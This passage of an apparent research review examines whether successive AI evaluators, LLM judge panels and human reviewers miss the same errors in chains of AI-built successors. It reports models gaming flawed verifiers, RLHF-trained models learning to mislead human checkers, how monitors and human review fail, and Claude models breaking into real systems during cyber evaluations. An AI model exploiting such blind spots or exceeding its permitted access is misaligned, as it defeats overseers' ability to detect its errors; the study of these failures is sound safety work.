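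Eicher then tried changing the evaluator over time. Gradually raising the correlation between score and value reduced the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered average test scores. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value when used alone. The best result came from combining the improving evaluator, the changing questions and mutation, which reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while scores stayed about the same. Eicher didn't test these measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

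The simulation also makes improvement easier than it would be in practice. The evaluator improves because Eicher raises ρ, and the new questions can target beliefs associated with bad outcomes. Developers who could identify such beliefs would already have solved much of the problem. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers instead revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, they may reinforce its blind spots.

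### Retraining on what a verifier accepts

Many developers already train models on the outputs of earlier models, after an evaluator, which researchers call a verifier, has removed the bad ones. If the verifier stays the same and this process repeats for long enough, does the model converge on the truth or on the verifier's mistakes?

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), an early theoretical paper, proves that repeatedly retraining a model on curated outputs alone drives it towards whatever the curator, or verifier, rewards most, while variation in the reward disappears. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that curating by several preferences instead of one can prevent the loss of variety.

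Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, give a more direct answer for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of unknown numbers from data. Their verifier has its own estimate of those numbers, which may be wrong. In each round, the model generates data, the verifier accepts the data that is close enough to its estimate, and the model is refitted to the accepted data alone. They prove that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but on the same estimate.

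Early results can therefore be misleading. Suppose the true number is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and the model's estimate starts at −2. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's error falls from 2 to about 0.02 after five rounds, then rises to 0.68 by the tenth and eventually approaches 1. The model improves overall, but its error is lowest after five rounds. If the model had started closer to the truth than the verifier, it would have ended up worse than it began.

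Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on a model that generates handwritten digits, starting with 500 real images. They kept the top 10% of its outputs for each digit and retrained it forty times. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and then levelled off slightly below that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off earlier or declined. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the small starting set and partly to the verifier, which too often rejected images that were harder to generate.

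A similar rise and plateau appeared in a small language model that summarised news. But the verifier in that experiment compared each summary with a reference summary, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a biased verifier. The proof is strong evidence about a simple loop that uses no fresh real data. The experiments make it plausible that something similar happens in larger models, but they don't show those models converging on a particular false belief.

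### Errors that never become training data

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies another kind of loop, in which a verifier checks the answers of a cheap "student" model. If the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger "teacher" model replaces it, and the student trains only on these replacements. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts go to users and never become training data.

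Suppose the student gets a share q of questions wrong at first, and the verifier misses a share m of those errors. The hidden errors then make up qm of all answers and the visible ones q(1 − m). If training eventually removes all the visible errors and the teacher makes no mistakes, the error rate that users experience settles at

qm − γq(1 − m),

where γ is the amount of hidden error that disappears for each unit of visible error corrected. If γ is zero, the hidden errors all remain.

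Rajput and colleagues tested this on an artificial classification task. Hidden errors started at 33% of answers and visible ones at 10%. After eight rounds, the error rate for users had levelled off at about 25%, while the verifier's estimate was under 5%. This implies γ was about 0.83, so correcting ten visible errors also removed about eight hidden ones.

This spillover is an important objection to the selection argument. In the earlier example of 90 easy errors and 10 hard ones, spillover that strong would mean that the first check's 82 corrections also eliminated all the hard errors. But Rajput and colleagues chose the verifier's blind region at random, so the hidden errors were probably much like the visible ones. Correcting visible errors may do much less to remove errors that are hard to detect because they differ in kind.

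In their simulation, using four verifiers with independent blind regions cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth cut it only to 22%, because most of those answers were outside the verifier's blind region.

Experiments on real language models couldn't confirm the predicted floor, because the training made the students worse. In one run on school mathematics problems, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The exact path may not be typical of other runs, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that a verifier can fail to detect when a loop is going wrong.

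They also ran a test that involved no training, in which they kept GPT-4o mini as the verifier and used larger and larger students. The verifier missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest student and 55% of those made by one 28 times the size. The largest student, 64 times the size of the smallest, fooled the verifier about as often as the second largest did. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are more convincing. If the same holds for safety errors, an evaluator's miss rate will rise as it judges more capable successors.

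### Whether training can find the blind spot

Reinforcement learning applies the same verifier thousands of times within one generation, so it can test more quickly whether random and systematic errors have different effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately unreliable verifiers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result.

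Systematic errors could do far more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one model learned to include it and levelled off at 64% correct. When the word was "python", the model began writing Python-like code with made-up results, and fewer than 1% of its answers were correct, compared with 86% under an accurate verifier. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so an average error rate measured before training couldn't predict the outcome.

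Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*. They find that the most important factor is whether the model can discover an error in the verifier and reproduce it. Some blind spots stay harmless. In one study, faulty tests for computer programs inflated a model's training score, but its performance on better tests didn't suffer, and the amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps. The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

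Accepting bad outputs seems to be worse than rejecting good ones, at least when a model trains on its own accepted programs. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), discarding three quarters of the correct programs did not measurably change later performance when the amount of training data stayed the same. Setting the false-positive rate to one quarter lowered performance by 1.6 percentage points. Developers can therefore make a verifier stricter even if it rejects more correct programs, as long as it also catches more errors.

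Selection by a fixed verifier doesn't always go wrong. *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran eight generations of self-training on a model for mapping land from overhead images, starting with six labelled tiles. The verifier's score, which measures overlap with the correct map, rose in every generation, from 53 to 62 out of 100. The selected models ranked in the same order on a hidden test as they did on the verifier's score. Over three runs, the final models averaged 59 on the hidden test, compared with 37 when the agent couldn't see the verifier's scores.

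## Whether different AI evaluators miss different errors

The selection argument depends on later evaluators missing many of the same errors as earlier ones. One remedy is to use evaluators with different weaknesses, so that each catches some of the errors the others miss. This works less well the more similar the evaluators' mistakes are, and researchers have begun to measure that similarity.

### Varied copies and self-correction

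Clymer gives a version of this reply in the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, drawing on the varied population of AI agents described earlier, each simulating a trusted expert. The agents could look for faults in one another, using ordinary questioning or lie detectors that read a model's internal states, and repair what they found. Developers could also delete a suspicious agent and give its work to others whose faults are hopefully unrelated. Clymer says he doesn't know whether the agents would manage this.

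Copies of one model can plausibly catch faults that arise after the copying. If one agent in ten picks up a strange goal during months of work, the other nine don't share it and may notice. But if the original model had a fault, all ten copies share it and have little reason to see it as a fault. Varied copies are therefore a better defence against drift than against errors from the original training.

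Clymer also suggests that developers could train a model against one detector, then use a different one to check whether the training had removed the deception or merely hidden it. One commenter replied that developers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or trained away their signal. They could find out with a second detector, unless training against the first had weakened it too. If both detectors rely on the same internal signal, they will probably fail together.

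*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, places more weight on self-correction. Redwood hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The first systems people defer to would not have to be perfect, and people could temporarily compensate for some of the systems' weaknesses, for instance by making the strategic decisions. The essay tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% given a good start, even if the systems have only a month or so before they must deal with outside dangers such as rival AI projects.

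The essay also says it is unclear how such a basin would work, how hard it would be to reach, or whether it exists. It assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming and anything else that would make their tests badly misleading.

Self-correction should work well for faults that a system can recognise. A model that knows it is careless with citations can check its successor's citations closely. But if its judgement about what counts as good evidence of safety is slightly poor, it will use that same judgement to check its successor. Redwood Research accepts that people can't effectively check this kind of work, so self-correction depends on the first systems having good judgement that nobody can easily confirm.

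### Better evaluators in later generations

A related reply is that evaluators improve. Redwood Research expects AI systems to develop better evaluations over time, and a better evaluator could also re-examine what earlier ones approved.

This could make a large difference. In the earlier example, each generation adds ten hard errors and the evaluator misses 90% of the hard errors present, so 59 remain after ten generations. If each new evaluator's miss rate were instead a tenth lower than the last one's (90%, 81%, 73%, and so on), the number of surviving hard errors would peak at 19 in the fourth generation and drop to 6 by the tenth.

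Nearly all of this benefit comes from re-examining what earlier evaluators approved. If the improving evaluators looked only for errors that were new in each generation, 59 hard errors would remain after ten generations, the same number as with no improvement.

However, an evaluator has to improve relative to the systems it judges. The fixed verifier that Rajput and colleagues tested missed a much larger share of errors when it judged larger models. If errors become harder to spot as fast as evaluators get better at spotting them, the miss rate doesn't change.

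Re-examination also shows how good the earlier evaluator was. An error that a later evaluator finds in an approved system is one that the earlier evaluator missed in practice, not one planted to test it. Anthropic did this on a small scale when it followed up an error found in Mythos 5.1 and discovered that Mythos 5 had made it too. Such discoveries give only a minimum count of the earlier evaluator's misses, since they leave out errors that both evaluators missed. They may also come only after the flawed system has helped to build its successor.

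### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so agreement alone is poor evidence that they think alike. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

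similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

One measure of how similar models' errors are is zero for independent models and positive for models that tend to make the same mistakes. Another version of the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. By this second version, the mistakes of leading models have become more alike as the models have become more capable.

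*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm, a Stanford collection of test results. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger collection from Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

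In the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. A shared architecture added 7.6 points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Models sold under different brands may also be nearly the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

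These figures come from models answering the same questions, whereas an evaluator judges answers, which can be easier than producing them. Kim and colleagues' test of AI judges doesn't settle whether the figures apply to judging, because it uses each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the marking key. It shows that such a judge would overrate models weaker than itself, because it would mark shared mistakes as correct. The judge would also underrate stronger models, because it would mark their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

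Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model, for example, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The bias remained for all nine judges after they controlled for accuracy, and it wasn't limited to models from the judge's own family. So a company can't avoid the bias just by keeping a model from judging its own answers.

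They also trained strong models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, presumably because the weaker model's answers then contained more information that the strong model lacked.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often have several models vote, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. The usual way to measure how much the extra votes add is to calculate the panel's *effective size*, which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as little as the panel's does. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

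n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the effective size is n. If ρ is one, the judges always err together and the effective size is one. For any value in between, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many judges are added.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine well-known models from seven families. The main task was to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the models' verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives the nine judges an effective size of 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have an effective size of only 2.6.

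The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, though identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped.

The judges shared some mistakes that people did not make. When all nine were wrong, they had often seen a contradiction where most people saw none. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure. On items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel's effective size was still only 2.7.

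Most of Kohli's study compares answers to the same questions, but in one part the nine models judge other models' work by choosing the better of two responses. Accuracy was much higher in that part, at 93%, and the effective size was slightly lower, at 2.0.

Although the panel has an effective size of two, the other seven judges are still useful if developers use the panel to find errors instead of to decide the final answers. In the main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29. If a person reviewed the other 681 items and always got them right, only those 29 errors would remain, compared with 280 after a majority vote. This would save little work, but it shows that judges with strongly correlated errors can still expose most of one another's mistakes, as long as developers investigate disagreements instead of letting the majority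 decide. Independent judges would have made practically no unanimous errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied only models judging other models' responses. They made ten judges from five small open models, using two styles of prompt for each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most capable judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that the second is also wrong in about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

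Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and two judges each make real mistakes on another 4% of items, independently of each other. Both judges will appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because both are marked wrong whenever the key is wrong. The correlation between the errors of one of these judges and those of a judge who is right only two times in three would be 0.10. Hossain and colleagues observed a similar pattern, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of the small ones.

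Their own test for mislabelled items, which flipped up to 10% of the labels, hardly changed the result for the ten weaker judges. But wrong labels matter much more for accurate judges, because they make few real errors and correct answers marked wrong are a larger share of their apparent errors. Wrong labels could also explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes in the two 2025 studies. They are unlikely to explain the high correlations among less accurate models, so the evidence that models share errors is stronger than the evidence that they share more of them as they improve.

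### Mixing model families

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested directly whether using models from different families removes the shared blind spot. Pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, judged the same fixed claims rather than each other's work. Most of the comparisons used *probes* instead of the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, in this case to predict whether a claim is true.

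If two evaluators accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

which is the earlier covariance formula in terms of correlation. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation again fell, from 0.42 to 0.35, and the share of false claims that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

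The formula helps explain why the benefit was so small. If two evaluators each accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each evaluator's error rate to 7% reduces it to 2.8%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than using evaluators from different model families, and choosing a less accurate model for variety can cancel the benefit.

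The same was true of the probes. Both probes in a pair accepted 9% of false claims, compared with 13% for pairs of written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". An evaluator that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and two evaluators that both do so must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to establish that at least 11% were false.

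This check can't detect an evaluator that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues point out that models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so nearly all their remaining errors are of this kind. Training for consistency would therefore produce errors that the check can't detect.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have faced the same question. The 27-version experiment mentioned earlier, reported in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Programmers at two universities worked separately from one specification for a program that decides from radar echoes whether a missile is approaching. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random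 test cases.

*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the experiment's results. The average version failed on about seven cases in 10,000. In pairs with one version from each university, both versions failed together on about one case in 92,000. That was 30 times as often as independence would predict, but 64 times less often than a single version failed. This 64-fold reduction contradicts some later writers, who took the experiment as proof that separate versions are useless.

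Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio to other projects. If both universities' programs had been a hundred times more reliable, assuming that pairs always do 64 times better than a single version would predict a failure rate for pairs a hundred times higher than assuming that they always do 30 times worse than independence. There is no theory for choosing between these assumptions, so the ratios also can't predict how well two AI evaluators would do together.

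*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work traced most of the shared failures to a few types of fault. It attributes such failures to programmers with the same training or reference materials misreading a specification in the same way. AI models have a lot more in common than such programmers do, since developers train them on much of the same text. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds that programs written by AI don't come from separate teams. Developers have to create any differences through their choice of model, programming language and prompt.

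Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the idea to teams that deliberately use different methods. A problem that is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so two versions could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. They showed that teams who make different design decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. Popov and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance whether this will be enough for independence, but argue that requiring different methods is still sound when developers don't know how reliable each will be.

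Littlewood and colleagues analysed a railway-signalling experiment in which two methods of finding faults complemented each other. The organisers planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for them by reading the code, and 36 others by running it. The students who read the code missed 70% of the faults that involved one feature of train routes, while those who ran it missed only 29%. Of the other faults, those who read the code missed 33% and those who ran it missed 55%.

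From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues estimated how many faults would survive two checks. Reading the code twice would leave 24% of them, and running it twice would leave 31%. Doing each once would leave 19%, slightly fewer than the 21% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. Sixteen planted faults are too few to support a general figure, but people with the same basic training, looking for the same faults, missed different ones because they used different methods.

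### Traits that pass through filtered data

Models can also become more alike when one learns from another's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In the experiments described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found that this happened when the two models shared a base model, meaning both started from the same trained network, and generally not when their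 bases differed.

An evaluator from any model family would find nothing wrong with the numbers if it judged them by their meaning, so using varied evaluators would help little at this point in a chain. Using a different base model for the successor would help more, because the pattern in the numbers seems to affect only models closely related to the one that produced them.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depends on the prompt. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the researchers tested the student with the standing instructions it had seen in training. With no instructions, the share was only 13%.

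These results make it less likely that traits would spread this way through ordinary training. But they also mean that a test with the wrong prompt could miss nearly all of a trait the student picked up.

### Which differences help most

Changing the prompt does the least to make judges' errors differ. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' output more random, but the nine judges' effective size stayed at about 2.2 each time. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt had an effective size of 2.6. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, which Kohli's panel did not.

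Retraining the same model with different random choices is not much better. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one Qwen model, varying only the random choices, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11. This suggests that Clymer's varied copies may also share many errors, unless they come to differ far more than these two judges did.

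Evaluators that work differently may still have the same weaknesses. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. All of them judged work such as essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the rate was 86.5%, compared with 48% if errors had been independent.

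That other decision model was adapted from a Qwen language model, so it was less different than it looked. Some of the errors may also be differences of opinion with the people who set the standard, since they often disagreed with each other.

Leading models from different companies make errors that are about as correlated as those of models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Combining strong models with weak ones had a much larger effect. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

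The small models' higher error rate limits the value of that increase. They were wrong 34% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the leading models. Together with the correlations, these rates imply that a small model would miss about 43% of a leading model's errors, only slightly fewer than the 48% that a leading model from another company would miss. The small model would also wrongly disagree with the leading model on 29% of all items, compared with 6% for the other leading model, so its objections would be weak evidence of an error.

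Companies can also run their own tests on each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their alignment tests in summer 2025, using public models with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

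An exchange like this varies the scenarios, the graders and the people who decide what to look for, so it should expose more errors than a second model running the first company's tests. The results don't show how many errors both companies' tests would miss, which we would need to know to estimate the remaining risk.

On this evidence, a second AI evaluator is well worth having, but its misses aren't independent of the first one's, so developers can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many errors both will miss. A second leading model would probably catch about half of what the first one misses on tasks like these, and a third would add less. A different method of looking for errors is a more promising way to find the rest, as it was with the railway programs, but nobody has shown a comparable gain for AI evaluators looking for misalignment.

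## Whether independent human checks break the selection

Few available evaluators differ from an AI system as much as a person does. Human reviewers are not derived from the previous generation of models, so the errors they miss should be largely unrelated to those an AI evaluator misses. If so, a human check in every generation would keep removing errors that the AI evaluators miss.

Human checks could help a lot even if people are poor reviewers. In the earlier chain, where each generation inherits the surviving errors and adds 90 easy and 10 hard ones, the stock of errors settles at 100 when only the AI evaluator checks. Suppose a person also checks each generation and misses half the errors of both kinds. Together they miss 5% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, and the stock settles at about 13. If the person instead missed only 10% of the easy errors but 95% of the hard ones,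 they would find 81 or 82 of every 100 new errors rather than 50, yet the stock would settle at about 60.

Whether human checks break the selection depends mostly on whether they are independent, and a check isn't independent just because a person does it. The person's weaknesses have to differ from the AI evaluator's, so that errors the AI finds hard to detect are no harder than usual for the person. The person also has to judge the evidence directly, because reading the AI evaluator's report won't reveal an error that the report leaves out. And developers must not use the human verdict, or a good prediction of it, as a training target, because later systems can then learn errors that people are bad at detecting.

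### Errors that people are badly placed to find

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-made research to be harder for people to spot than errors in human research, partly because of optimisation pressure and partly because AI agents make mistakes unlike human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which alerts the model being tested. Models can also recognise from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a similar hint could reach the model in ways that no reviewer would think to check.

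Strange mistakes seem to support the case for human checks when they are obvious on sight, but to count against it when a reviewer has to know what to look for. For example, a person who opens the folder will probably see that the file name is a mistake, while an AI reviewer that would have chosen the same name may not.

AI agents also produce research faster than people can read it, so there are more errors in total and reviewers are under more pressure to hurry. When Anthropic searched its own records in the summer of 2026, for example, an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and Anthropic had Claude review them. A person who spent ten minutes on each would have needed about 770 working years.

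People can read only a tiny share of such material, and usually an AI system chooses which share. They could read a random sample instead, but would rarely find a problem. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Someone who read 500 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six.

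People may be unable to follow some arguments. For example, a method for aligning a superintelligence might rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb that an AI system drew from patterns in vast amounts of data. A reviewer who can't follow an argument will miss its errors whether or not an AI evaluator catches them, so the human review is statistically independent of the AI evaluator's but doesn't help find errors.

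The last difficulty is that papers can depend on the same assumption even when each one is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, all of which assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the papers are worthless without it, ten papers can't justify much more confidence than one. Extra human reviewers may not help, because people share biases, and researchers also share assumptions. The connections between papers can also be hard to see when there are thousands of them.

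Bowkis and colleagues think developers could improve human judgement by choosing and training reviewers carefully, giving them better tools, or having experts revise their opinions in structured rounds. But they doubt this will be enough. They give plausible reasons for their doubt but don't measure how much each one matters.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on using human approval as a training target. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The ratings used in training usually come from a reward model, which is itself trained on earlier human ratings.

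Wen and colleagues tested small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming tasks, it rose from 30% to 48%.

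These evaluators were not the people whose ratings had trained the models. In the programming task, the training didn't use human ratings. It rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly rely on simple tests. Yet the resulting programs fooled students who wrote their own tests. So keeping one reviewer's verdicts out of training isn't enough if developers train on other people's verdicts, or on a good imitation of how people check.

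The surviving errors also seem to result from selection. After training, wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that the students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On the reading questions, the models became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the training. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether experts with more time would do better. In 2025, researchers who had reviewed the code reported on LessWrong that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect.

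When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the danger comes from a flawed reward rather than from training itself. The experiment is best read as showing how approval can diverge from correctness, but the size of the effect in current systems is still unknown.

### Checking after an AI system has checked

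Human reviewers can lose their independence simply by working alongside a machine, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mostly of medical studies, found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The effect can be much larger. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when that rating was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Asking reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the machine's should reduce this bias, but it can't help with material the machine never showed them.

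A second problem is that people are worse at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A good filter makes errors rare in the documents that people review. Suppose one document in ten has a serious error and an AI evaluator removes nine in ten of the flawed documents. About 1% of the documents that reach a person are then flawed. If people reviewed documents the way they searched Wolfe's images, they would miss 30% of these errors, and 3% of the original errors would get past both checks. The human miss rate measured on unfiltered documents would be 16%, which would lead us to expect only 1.6%. This difference would arise even if the person and the AI evaluator had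 unrelated weaknesses.

A hospital study found a gap similar to the one in the laboratory. In 2013, Karla Evans and colleagues reported slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same hundred cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Searching images differs from reading research, though, and some of the laboratory effect came from hasty answers, which people corrected when another experiment let them.

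People can also overrule a machine's correct decision. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so models trained in those environments for longer than they should have. By the spring, the monitors were also flagging environments faster than people could deal with them.

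If either the monitor or a human reviewer can block a flawed environment, the reviewer can only add to what the monitor catches. If a reviewer must confirm every flag, a flaw is caught only when the monitor flags it and the reviewer agrees. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of flawed environments and reviewers uphold 80% of those correct flags. The process then catches 72% of flawed environments, fewer than the monitor would catch alone. Human confirmation still helps to filter out false alarms, but it does not find flaws the monitor missed.

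### When two reviewers agree

Developers with two reviewers might try to estimate how many errors both missed by looking at how far their findings overlap. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, known as capture–recapture. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, the formula is

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both.

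Suppose an AI evaluator and a person both check the earlier set of 100 errors, and each misses 10% of the 90 easy ones and 90% of the 10 hard ones. On average, each finds 82 errors, and 73 of these are the same. The person finds 73 of the AI evaluator's 82, or 89%, so the person seems to find 89% of all errors. This gives an estimated total of 82 × 82 ÷ 73, or about 92. The two reviewers find 91 different errors between them, so only about one seems to be left, when there are actually nine.

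The estimate is wrong because one reviewer found mostly easy errors, so the other found most of them too. The table shows what happens if the two reviewers are equally good but some errors are hard for only one of them.

| Hard errors in common | Found by both | Found in total | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 73 | 91 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 94 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
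| 1, as expected by chance | 67 | 97 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| None | 67 | 97 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

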